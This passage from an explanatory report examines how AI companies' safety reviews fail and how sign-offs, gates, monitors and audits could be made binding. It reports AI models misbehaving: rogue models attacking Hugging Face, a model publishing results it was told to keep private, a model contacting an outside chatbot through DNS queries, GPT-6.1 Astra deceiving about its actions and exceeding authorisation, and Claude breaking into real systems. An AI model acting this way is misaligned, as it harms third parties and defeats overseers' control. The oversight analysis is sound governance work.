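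Some critics alleged a more serious breach. The framework commits OpenAI to halt development of a Critical model until it has specified suitable safeguards. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Calvin and Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, both thought the July models seemed to qualify as Critical. Johnston also said OpenAI could disagree, because the framework's definition calls for unknown security flaws "of all severity levels" and those used against Hugging Face might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not respond to Nolan's questions about whether the models were Critical, and promised a technical report. In September, it called Astra the first model it had classified as Critical, which implies that it had not given the July research model that classification.

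Johnston also argued that the hack undermined OpenAI's defence of GPT-5.3-Codex, because the July models had worked independently for days. The autonomy of these later models does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February, but it makes the same exemption harder for OpenAI to rely on again.

On 26 August, OpenAI published a technical report on the incident, as did two independent research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, the latter of which studies how to control AI systems. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed some matters. OpenAI (2026) said it had also brought in the security company CrowdStrike to check its understanding of what the models had done.

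The day before its first announcement about Hugging Face, OpenAI disclosed that it had withdrawn a different internal model. Among other misbehaviour, that model had posted its test results publicly on the code-sharing site GitHub after OpenAI told it to keep them private. Staff logged the incidents, took the model down, improved its safeguards and put it back into internal use. This suggests that OpenAI's internal checks can work even when they slow its research. But OpenAI disclosed the GitHub incident at least ten weeks after it happened, and had meanwhile celebrated the model's mathematical achievements without mentioning the incident, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

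### Astra and the missing Critical standard

The Preparedness Framework describes what a Critical model can do, but not the safeguards it needs. OpenAI expected to add them in time but did not promise to. It did commit to halting development until it has specified them, and that commitment applied to Astra.

*Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that by 18 August 2026 OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra might be Critical. OpenAI kept part of Astra's training and testing on hold until it could move the work to more secure systems. It restarted its largest training run on 28 August, designated Astra as Critical on 1 September and released it two days later. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes the protections in place at release as significantly strengthened.

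Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI improvised these measures "at the moment of need" instead of drawing them from existing standards. It also notes that OpenAI promised to review the framework's sufficiency at least once a year, yet the framework was 17 months old and did not reflect the company's new structure. The document's age does not prove that OpenAI skipped the annual review, because a review can end without changes.

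OpenAI says the framework guided its response. In June 2025, when its models were approaching the High threshold for biology, it had announced stronger safeguards, more testing and work with outside experts, and it described its treatment of Astra as an application of the same principle. OpenAI did pause work and require stricter security for the model. Whether this kept its promise depends on whether announcing safeguards for one model counts as specifying a Critical standard. The framework does not settle that question, so it is disputed whether OpenAI broke the promise, although the sequence of events is established.

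This is closest to the type of failure in which a developer rewrites its commitment, except that OpenAI had never written the relevant part. The company decided what a Critical model needed when it already had one to release, so a strict standard would have delayed its own product.

### Anthropic, Google and xAI

In October 2024, Anthropic published its first check on whether it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy and reported several lapses. It had finished one set of evaluations three days late, and its staff had been unclear about where to record changes to some of the tests. Other evaluations had left out standard techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step, that might have slightly improved its performance. Anthropic's own account establishes that these reviews were incomplete, though the company judged the risk minimal in every case. The missing techniques matter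 more than the delay because they could have changed the results. Anthropic also reported a more serious lapse, in which its biological-weapons filters did not run on contractors' chats for eleven months, but this was a failure of a safeguard in use rather than of a review.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish its first safety document for the model, a short model card, until about three weeks later. In 2023 it had promised the White House that it would publish reports on significant new public releases. Google said that the release was experimental and that it had already tested the model for safety. Whether Google broke its promise is disputed, because that depends on whether an experimental model that the public can use counts as a release. Nothing in this case shows that Google skipped a test, but outsiders couldn't see which tests it had run during those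 three weeks.

xAI missed a deadline for the rules themselves. In February 2025 it published a draft safety framework and said that it would finish a revised version within three months. The date passed in May without an announcement, as the Midas Project pointed out, and xAI published the framework in August. The missed deadline is established. xAI may have reviewed its models during that summer, but it had no final framework against which anyone could have checked those reviews.

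### Who noticed

| Case | Kind of failure | Strength of the evidence | Who brought it to light |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | Review never happened | Test established, bypass reported | Insiders, who told a director and later journalists |
| GPT-4 features, 2022 | Misreported approval, falsified only if deliberate | Reported | A director who asked for documents |
| Model in Murati's testimony | Attempt to skip a review | Sworn testimony | An executive who checked with a lawyer |
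| GPT-4o, 2024 | Rushed, possibly incomplete | Rush reported and conceded, breach disputed | Employees who spoke to a newspaper |
| Anthropic's evaluations, 2024 | Incomplete | Established | Anthropic |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Late public report | Delay established, breach disputed | Outsiders who noticed the missing report |
| xAI's framework, 2025 | Late rules | Established | A watchdog group |
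| Anthropic's contractor chats, 2025–26 | Safeguard not running | Established | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026 | Commitment reinterpreted | Disputed | A watchdog group |
| Hugging Face, 2026 | Review missing or incomplete | Decisions established, breach disputed | The victim |
| Astra, 2026 | Standard not written in time | Sequence established, breach disputed | Advocates who compared OpenAI's announcements with its framework |

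Insiders revealed four of the eleven cases, and outsiders found another four by comparing published documents with published promises. Anthropic reported two of its own, and the last became known when Hugging Face disclosed that it had been attacked. No regulator or outside auditor found any of them first.

The cases that outsiders found all left a public trace, such as a passed deadline or a sentence in a system card, but those that insiders found did not. Toner and Murati each discovered a discrepancy by checking what Altman had told them against a second source, and their accounts took more than two years to reach the public.

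None of the eleven is a proven case of deliberate falsification. Such cases are rare in the public record, which may be because few people at AI developers falsify reviews or because falsification often goes undetected. A manager can invent a test result and still have a file that looks complete, and an outsider who reads only the system card has nothing to check it against.

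## How can a company make its own sign-off binding?

OpenAI's chief executive can release a model over the objections of the company's safety advisers, and the staff who tested GPT-4o in 2024 worked towards a launch date their leaders had already chosen. A company can make its reviews harder to override by changing who has the power to block a release, or by building the block into its software. It can also promise an outsider that it will not override such a block.

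OpenAI has tried versions of all of these. Its most detailed proposal is its guidelines from 28 September 2026, under which a developer would write a safety case before starting or continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI said it was still working on a framework to codify the practices. The guidelines do not cover deployment, so they do not change the chief executive's power over releases.

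### Who the reviewer works for

A reviewer is easier to overrule if the person who wants to ship the model also controls the reviewer's pay, staff and promotion. Suppose Larkfield's chief biosecurity tester works for the head of research, who has promised that L4 will be ready by June. The head of research may be able to get a favourable report without ordering one, by giving the tester two assistants instead of six or by moving the last difficult tester to another project. If the tester reports to a board committee instead, the head of research loses that influence.

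In the summer of 2026, OpenAI merged safety and research under one vice-president, Mia Glaese, who reports to the chief research officer, Mark Chen, according to *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*. In the memo announcing the change, Chen acknowledged that the demands on safety were increasing because OpenAI was training and releasing models faster. OpenAI also dissolved its Preparedness team, which had tested whether models could aid a biological or cyber attack (Goryachev 2026, citing the Financial Times). Senior staff in several other teams continued the testing, but no single team was responsible for it any longer.

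The merger may make models safer, because safety staff who work inside research see a model earlier and can change how the company trains it, while a separate department may first see the model when it is nearly finished. But the merger does not help a reviewer who wants to refuse sign-off. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommended two dedicated bodies, a team and an overseeing board, to supervise internal deployment and enforce the company's safety framework. Management could still weaken these bodies through a reorganisation, without changing the framework.

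OpenAI's September guidelines include a more modest measure, a dissent report. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and estimates the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The report puts any objections in writing, so a leader who goes ahead cannot later claim not to have known about them. Larkfield could defeat the purpose by assigning the report to a junior colleague the day before the deadline.

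### Several vetoes

Under the guidelines, the safety case then goes to senior leaders, each of whom can stop the training run. 卜 reported in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for a Chinese financial news site, that these leaders include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist.

Extra vetoes help most when their holders judge independently. If each of three reviewers would catch a dangerous run half the time, and their mistakes were unrelated, the run would get past all three only one time in eight. If all three relied on the same summary from the training team and missed the same flaw, the second and third vetoes would add nothing. Extra vetoes also block more safe runs. If each reviewer wrongly refused one safe run in ten, three independent reviewers would block about 27% of safe runs.

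The three veto holders at OpenAI are not very independent. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports that the leaders responsible for a training run include heads and vice-presidents of research, so one veto holder may be reviewing their own project. If the summer's reporting lines are still in place, the head of safety also works under research. Anyone who can replace a veto holder could get around a veto by appointing someone more agreeable. Federal rules bar officials from approving US medical research that an ethics committee has rejected, but OpenAI could remove its vetoes by editing its own document.

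Oddly, the guidelines would let a head of safety stop OpenAI from training a model, but only advise against selling it once it was trained.

### Gates and automatic pauses

A company can program its release system to block any model that lacks the recorded approvals. Larkfield could compute a fingerprint of L4's weights, a short code that changes if anyone alters them, and have each reviewer sign that code. Its servers would then load only weights with a full set of signatures. This would stop Larkfield from selling the June version of L4 based on tests of the April version, because two more months of training would have changed the code.

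In November 2026, OpenAI announced Control Room, a gate for its research jobs. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) describes how it works. Any research job in which a model acts as an agent must have an approved safety case. The job receives an identification number, and whenever it requests output from a model, the software that runs the model checks that the job still has permission. If a monitoring system orders a stop, the model stops producing output for that job within 35 seconds. The delay exists because the software stores recent permissions for a short time instead of checking with Control Room on every request.

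According to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*, the job's code may keep running, but it can no longer get anything from the model through the controlled system. OpenAI therefore doesn't have to rely on a research program to shut itself down. If Control Room fails, the system refuses every request. OpenAI applied that rule to frontier research first and said it would extend it to other research within days, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*. The company also keeps checking for models that staff run outside the system.

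A gate checks only that an approval exists, so if reviewers approve a poor safety case, the job still runs. Whoever administers the gate can also add an exception for an urgent launch. Larkfield could make this harder by requiring two departments to approve each exception and sending the log to the board. CIOL notes that OpenAI has given no figures on how often Control Room has ended jobs or how many of those stops followed false alarms. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether Control Room has ever stopped a job that OpenAI badly wanted to continue.

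Automatic pauses guard against the risk that nobody responds to a warning. Under rules OpenAI described in August 2026, its monitors page the safety, security and research teams when they detect a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If the teams cannot show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The rules therefore expect an engineer who is unsure to stop the work, but the pause is not automatic, because a person still has to carry it out.

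The September guidelines would remove that step by automatically pausing the affected training if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time. But acknowledging an alert doesn't require resolving it, so an engineer could prevent the pause by pressing a button without opening the logs. The safest policy would combine August's burden of proof with September's automatic stop, which Control Room makes technically possible.

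Monitoring has worked at least once. According to The Insider, OpenAI said a monitor caught the September incident in which a model in training contacted an outside chatbot. The model sent its messages through DNS queries, which computers normally use to look up web addresses. But a monitor can't trigger a pause if it is switched off, as OpenAI's were during the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. Staff who tire of false alarms may also raise the alert threshold.

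### Pay and performance reviews

OpenAI also recommends that the senior leaders in charge of a training run be held accountable for its safety case and for the response to any incident, including in their performance reviews. Otherwise, a research head may be promoted for launching quickly and face no consequences for a poor safety review record.

The effect of tying leaders' pay to safety depends on how much weight the company gives to safety. If Larkfield's research head can earn a $1 million bonus for launching L4 on time and lose $50,000 for a weak safety case, the research head still gains by rushing. Penalising leaders for incidents can also discourage them from recording any. Larkfield would do better to have someone outside research judge the research head on whether the tests were complete and the reports prompt.

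OpenAI said in September that it was already putting its recommendations into practice, but that doesn't show how far it has got. The table separates the proposals from the rules OpenAI has said are in effect.

| Device | What OpenAI recommended in September 2026 | What OpenAI has described as in force |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | Required before starting or continuing frontier reinforcement learning | Required for research jobs in which a model acts as an agent (November) |
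| Objections | A dissent report and a veto for each senior reviewer | Introduction under way in September |
| Response to alerts | Automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time | Staff must pause if they cannot clear a top-priority alert in 30 minutes (August); monitors can order a stop (November) |
| Performance reviews | Leaders answer for the safety case and incident response | Introduction under way in September |
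| Release of a model | Not covered | A safety review before each stage (November), with the 2025 framework's chain of approval |

### The agreements with California and Delaware

OpenAI can change all of these devices without asking anyone, but its agreements with two state attorneys general are harder to change. In October 2025, OpenAI completed its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed this in return for 20 concessions, recorded in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware. The most important concession, according to Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, is that on safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of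 humanity.

Directors normally weigh what a decision will cost the shareholders. Under OpenAI's mission, directors have to leave shareholders' profits out of a safety decision, even if delaying a model would lose the company $2 billion. But a director could still vote for a fast release out of a sincere belief that humanity will be worse off if a less careful competitor takes the lead.

The agreements also give a role to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI nonprofit's board. The committee oversees how the company develops and deploys models, and Not For Private Gain describes it as having an effective approval right over the company's safety decisions. It can require safeguards and halt a release. The nonprofit can also appoint and remove the company's directors.

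OpenAI had arranged similar checks before. William reported in *OpenAI Introduces New Governance Model for AI Safety Oversight* that the company had authorized its board to withhold a model that its leaders considered safe. OpenAI explained in 2023 that its joint board with Microsoft also had to approve either company's deployment of a model above a certain level of ability. Microsoft reportedly bypassed that board in India, which suggests that a partner that also wants the product on the market may be poor at enforcing the rule, whereas a state attorney general has no product to launch.

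The committee's chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit that the committee had twice formally asked OpenAI to delay a model. He said its requests for more information had also caused delays on many other occasions, and that nobody had pushed back. This is the best public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI's management can slow a release, but it is limited because the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Managers who accept a short delay without complaint might still resist if the committee refused to let them release a product.

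Not For Private Gain doubts that the committee can do its job. All its members are part-time directors, and the group found no public evidence that they have their own staff to oversee the company. By September 2026, Kolter was the only director of the nonprofit who was not also on the company's board, so the nonprofit's other directors were largely supervising themselves. Two new directors, David Vélez and Robin Vince, had joined both boards, and each runs a company that is an OpenAI customer.

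The agreements gave the nonprofit a year from the restructuring to have a second director who sits only on its own board. On 9 September, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, announced that he was joining the nonprofit's board and the committee. He fills that place if he stays off the company's board. He also brings expertise that a part-time committee may lack. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce to an acceptable level the risk of losing control of AI. He added that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

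Outsiders can't yet verify much about the committee. OpenAI has not explained publicly what counts as a safety and security decision, so it's unclear when the committee's approval right applies. For example, if managers wanted to remove monitors from an internal test to save computing power and classed that as a research decision, the committee might never hear about it. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish the contract language and the nonprofit board's resolution on the committee's authority, and to confirm that the committee's rights would survive a stock-market listing.

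Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is more independent of management than OpenAI's committee but has less direct power over a model's release. Its trustees hold no shares, while most members of OpenAI's nonprofit board also help run the company. OpenAI's committee can halt a release directly, but the trust would have to work through the directors it elects, except in the marginal-risk cases. An ideal body would have the trust's independence, the committee's power, and a full-time staff.

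### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the day it published its guidelines, OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor about its own actions and that it went beyond what users had authorised. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*.

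Testing clearly affected the decision. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, the model had improved at completing tasks that earlier versions abandoned, so OpenAI gave up a real gain in ability. The company also disclosed unflattering results that outsiders might never have discovered.

But the same faults would have made GPT-6.1 Astra a bad product, because businesses don't want to pay for an agent that misreports its work or uses outside services without permission. Withholding the model was also less of a sacrifice because OpenAI had released the previous Astra model less than a month before and planned to keep refining the underlying model for later versions. Neither Rai nor Digital Trends reports that the Safety Advisory Group or the board's committee voted, or that the model had crossed a capability threshold.

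The most likely explanation is that management made an ordinary product decision based on the safety tests. This still counts in OpenAI's favour, since a company that ignored its tests would have shipped the model. But it doesn't show that a review could have stopped a launch that management wanted. A better test would be a model that customers loved but reviewers considered dangerous, such as one that did whatever its users asked, including helping with a cyberattack.

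### When the company can rewrite the rule

Even a veto that nobody can override does little to bind a company that can change what its reviewers must check. In version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, for example, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause and defended the change by pointing to its competitors.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. He said the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities" (quoted by Gallagher in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). He did not believe Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under this pressure.

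The pressure matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose Larkfield's testers think there is a 40% chance that L4 could help a novice build a biological weapon. If crossing the threshold means three weeks of work on extra safeguards, Larkfield can assume the worst without much delay. If it means a year's pause while competitors carry on, everyone involved has a reason to wait for clearer proof. The company then records a different finding from the same test results, so a strict rule could leave the public with a less accurate picture of what the model can do.

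Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, describes two cases that make this plausible. In August 2025, xAI adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK test. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and argued that the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%. That may reflect a real improvement, but a score just under the limit is also what one would expect if the company were aiming only to pass.

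The second case concerns what counts as a new model. In February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which then scored 84.6% on one difficult test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework required new evaluations after a material increase in performance. A spokesperson first said that the evaluations of the older model applied, then that Google had carried out additional ones. A week later, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gallagher suspects, based on the timing and the scores, that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along.

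Karnofsky is probably right about the pressure, but weakening the consequence is only one way to relieve it. Anthropic could have kept the pause and let an outside evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. A company can also treat a model as dangerous until tests rule that out, so that unclear evidence no longer favours a launch.

Softening the rule may also just move the pressure to a later decision. Without an automatic pause, Larkfield can freely admit that L4 has dangerous abilities, but it then faces commercial pressure to judge the remaining risk acceptable. That question is vaguer, so outsiders would find it harder to recognise a bad answer.

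According to Gallagher, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted in July 2024 that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient. They reasoned that the investors and computing suppliers who pay for training would not tolerate promises that cut into returns. Karnofsky and these critics both doubt that one company can keep an expensive promise while its competitors make none. Anthropic responded by promising less, while Gallagher concludes that somebody other than the companies should write the standards.

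Companies can also keep their detailed promises separate from their legal duties. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate framework to comply with it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. OpenAI did something similar in May 2026. Its Frontier Governance Framework applies mainly to models it has deployed externally and, according to Not For Private Gain, leaves out the Preparedness Framework's commitment to halt development of a Critical model. The stricter promises are therefore in the document the company can abandon at less legal risk. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework contains practices that go beyond current law. That is a fair defence of having two documents, but it also explains why the law may not hold the company to the stricter one.

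A promise that is in neither document is even easier to weaken. On 12 September 2026, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators inside OpenAI the same access as employees. In November, the company signed agreements with four organisations that base their access on what each evaluation needs. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the pledge. OpenAI did not mention the pledge when it announced the agreements.

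### Making changes harder

Developers need to revise their frameworks, but a company may also weaken a rule because a particular model is about to break it. A notice period would prevent this most directly. Larkfield, for example, could be required to announce any weaker rule 90 days ahead and to keep applying the old rule to models already in training. If it then raised its biological threshold a week before L4 crossed it, the old threshold would still apply to L4. Stricter rules could take effect immediately.

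Some revisions both strengthen and weaken a policy. Anthropic's version 3 introduced Risk Reports and removed the commitment to pause. A notice rule could treat these changes separately, with the reports starting immediately and the commitment to pause staying in force until the notice period ended. The rule would also need to cover new interpretations. Otherwise a company could keep the text unchanged and announce on launch day that it means something else, as critics accuse OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

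Requiring an outsider's consent would bind a company more tightly. Anthropic's board has to consult the trust before it changes the policy, but it could instead be required to get the trust's agreement before weakening the policy. One objection is that an outside body might keep a bad rule in place because it doesn't understand the technology. Gallagher reports that Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, has argued that the field changes too fast for policymakers to define the best standards. His argument has less force here because the company would still write its own rules and could tighten them freely.

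Publishing reasons is the easiest of these measures, and the Seoul commitments already call for it. It lets outsiders check a company's explanation against the facts, which is why Karnofsky's account was useful even to people who think Anthropic made the wrong choice. But a company can still go ahead if all it has to do is explain its decision.

All these measures may lead a company to make vaguer promises from the start, because it can't easily withdraw them later. Larkfield, for example, might replace its threshold for biological weapons with a pledge to take "appropriate" care, which it would never need to amend. Notice and consent therefore work best alongside minimum standards that the company did not write. Gallagher's model is financial auditing, in which a separate board writes the accounting rules and a federal regulator oversees that board.

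## How can outsiders and auditors detect a false or incomplete review?

No outside auditor was the first to find any of the eleven documented cases. Brundage and colleagues observe that most outside assessments of AI companies rely on public information and on products anyone can use. Such sources rarely reveal how a company ran a test or whether it held back a bad result. To find out, an auditor needs records that the developer can't secretly change and independent evidence to compare them with.

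### What a reviewer needs to keep

Suppose an auditor visits Larkfield a year after it released L4 and wants to know whether the biology tests in the review file took place. A page stating that L4 "passed" is of little use. The auditor needs to know which version of L4 was tested, which a fingerprint of its weights would establish, and the test settings, such as the prompts, the tools L4 could use, the number of attempts it had and whether its safeguards were on. According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic has warned that rearranging the answer options can change a model's score, and it advises developers to document their settings so that others can reproduce the result.

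Larkfield should keep every answer L4 gave as well as the scores, so that an auditor can mark the answers again and check whether the total matches. It should also record the times of each test and of the approval, along with any objections from staff. Without the objections, a decision that three testers opposed would look unanimous.

Write-once storage lets staff add entries to these records but not alter or delete them. If a tester finds a mistake in April's results, the correction goes in as a new dated entry and the April entry stays unchanged. Larkfield can get similar protection from ordinary storage by including a fingerprint of each entry in the next one, so that a changed entry no longer matches the fingerprint stored after it. An administrator could still rebuild the whole chain, but if Larkfield sends the latest fingerprint to its auditor every evening, the rebuilt chain won't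 match the fingerprints the auditor already has. The fingerprints don't reveal what the entries contain.

Write-once storage mainly stops people from changing a record afterwards, for example in the week after an accident. It does not stop a manager from inventing a result on the day of the test, and that false entry will have an authentic date.

A review that never happened leaves no file, so the auditor has to start from the server logs. If they show engineers using L4 from 3 March, and the first approval dates from 20 March, staff used the model for 17 days without sign-off. An incomplete review usually leaves a mismatch. For example, the model fingerprint in the file may match the April version while customers are using the June one, the file may contain seven tests when the framework requires eight, or the reviewers may have approved 900 pages of results 40 minutes after receiving them.

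Whoever falsifies a review can make the file consistent, so the auditor has to compare it with records that person doesn't control. If outside biologists tested L4, there is probably an invoice, a front-desk record and a log of their access to Larkfield's systems. The auditor can also ask the biologists. If Larkfield recorded its reviewers' refusal and then released the model anyway, the auditor can spot that more easily. If Larkfield instead raised its threshold, the dated versions of its framework will show that it did so a week before L4 would have crossed the old one.

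Models now produce some of this evidence, and their reports can be inaccurate. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research used AI agents for much of their analysis of the Hugging Face incident because there was too much material to read. Greenblatt later described the agents' output as "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

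### Spot checks

Repeating a whole review could take an auditor as long as the original took the company, so auditors check a sample. Suppose a fraction *f* of the claims in a large review file is false. A claim picked at random is true with probability 1 − *f*, and *n* such claims are all true with probability (1 − *f*)ⁿ. An auditor who re-runs *n* claims therefore has this chance of catching at least one false one:

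1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

If 5% of the claims are false, an auditor who re-runs the work behind 20 of them, chosen at random, has a 64% chance of catching at least one false claim. Re-running 59 raises that chance to 95%. The total number of claims hardly matters once it is large, so the auditor needs about 59 checks whether Larkfield has made 2,000 claims or 20,000.

The formula assumes that a re-run always exposes a false claim, which is optimistic for AI. A model may answer the same question differently each time it is run, so the second score will rarely equal the first, and a slightly falsified score can look like random variation. If a re-run exposes a false claim only half the time, the auditor's chance of finding one with 20 checks falls from 64% to 40%. This is another reason to keep the raw answers.

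A more serious problem is that a dishonest manager needs to falsify only the result that is blocking L4's release. Suppose the file reports 100 tests and the only false result is the one stating that L4 can't help a novice make a pathogen. An auditor who re-runs 20 tests at random has a 20% chance of picking that one. To have a 95% chance, the auditor would have to re-run 95.

Auditors should therefore first identify which results would have blocked the release if they had come out differently. If there are ten, the auditor can re-run all of them in half the time the random sample took. The auditor should still add a few surprise checks elsewhere, because a manager who knows which ten tests matter can falsify something else, such as the note confirming that the testers gave the model enough time.

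Auditors can't find a record by sampling if it is missing from the list they sample from. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had found them by scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed the model could have reached the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the company had relied on an AI agent's search, which missed a set of transcripts. Staff found the missing set, which contained a fourth incident, in August while gathering records to share with METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious.

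Re-checking the original 141,000 would not have uncovered the fourth incident, so an auditor has to ask how the company drew up its list. The episode also shows that an outside review can help before the reviewers read anything, because it forces the company to put its records together.

### Internal audit and compliance reviews

An internal auditor can do much of this work with little effort. Larkfield's auditor already knows where the logs are and could check every month that each model on the servers has a matching approval. Like the safety testers, the auditor should report to a committee of the board rather than to the head of research. But even a good internal auditor mainly reassures the directors, because the public cannot know what the auditor found.

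In 2025, Homewood and colleagues described how an outsider could check whether a developer follows its own safety framework. They considered accounting firms, consultants, law firms, security auditors, specialist AI auditors and organisations that test models, such as METR, as possible reviewers. An accountant knows how to trace a record to its source but may not recognise a badly designed biology test, while a model evaluator has the opposite problem. For all but the most basic version of the review, they suggest pairing one of the four largest accounting firms with an evaluation firm or other specialists.

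The reviewer could look at four kinds of evidence. Structural evidence, such as an organisation chart, shows how the company intends to govern itself. Procedural evidence, such as internal reports, shows how it carries out those intentions. Interviews can reveal whether staff follow the procedures. Technical evidence includes the code and the monitoring systems.

The reviewer could test the company against the framework as written, or first turn the framework into a list of specific controls. Writing the list takes more work, but it makes it harder for a company to pass on good intentions alone. For example, "appropriate safeguards" might become "the biological-weapons filter runs on every conversation, including those with contractors". A reviewer who checked that control against Anthropic's server settings could have found the gap in its filters in the first month rather than the eleventh.

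Homewood and colleagues also describe review packages of different strength. In the weakest, an accounting firm reads the structural documents whenever the company asks it to, the company announces that a review took place, and no launch has to wait for the findings. Such a review would miss nearly every failure described above, because reviewers can't learn from an organisation chart that Larkfield tested the wrong version of L4. In the strongest, the reviewers examine all four kinds of evidence every year, and the company publishes a summary and delays certain launches until it complies in the most important areas.

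Companies may hesitate to admit outside reviewers because a review takes up staff time and reviewers can leak what they see. Homewood and colleagues cite a study that found 247 security incidents caused by third parties at public companies between 2000 and 2020. A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by having reviewers read sensitive files in a secure room and by logging every file they open. But the paper also cites research showing that employees tend to do better work when they expect an audit, and that they sometimes tell a reviewer about problems they have kept from senior management.

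### How much an audit can rule out

"Independently audited" can mean many different things, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels. At higher levels, auditors take less of what the company gives them on trust and examine the whole organisation rather than mainly one system. The paper recommends level 1, which it equates with the best current practice, as a baseline for frontier AI, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.

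Only a level 4 audit could rule out that the company had deceived its auditors about something important. According to the paper, levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, technically or organisationally. A developer determined to deceive its auditors might therefore pass the best audit currently possible. To rule out deception at Larkfield, the auditors would need to know, for instance, that they had seen every server that runs L4.

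Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to expire. If Larkfield retrains L4 in July, a clean audit from June should lapse automatically instead of staying on the company's website until the next audit. They want auditors to choose the tests, because a company could leave out the ones it expects to fail.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. In August 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, The Next Web reported. In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and called their work "relatively lightweight". They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples withheld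 from the public. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reason will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that the assessment's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing the withheld examples, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, which readers of the public version could not have learned.

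In this review, METR's researchers could find weak arguments and contradictions in Anthropic's report, but they couldn't check whether Anthropic had run the tests as described because they had only the report. Anthropic gave METR more information, including unpublished material, for an earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6. METR (2026) agreed in March that the risk of that model enabling a catastrophe was very low. But it said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence that no one has when deciding whether to release a model.

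METR got much deeper access for a study of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. It analysed about 11 weeks of internal data, interviewed employees and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can at least see what is missing.

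Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He argued that publishing the details could show other developers how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports. His concern is reasonable, and the public is still better off trusting METR than Anthropic alone. But a second auditor who doubted METR's conclusion would have little to re-examine.

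The deeper access did produce a disagreement about a threshold. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought the models might plausibly have already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. An outsider's second opinion is especially valuable on such questions, because a developer that wrongly believes it hasn't reached a threshold won't act on it.

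### OpenAI's four assessors

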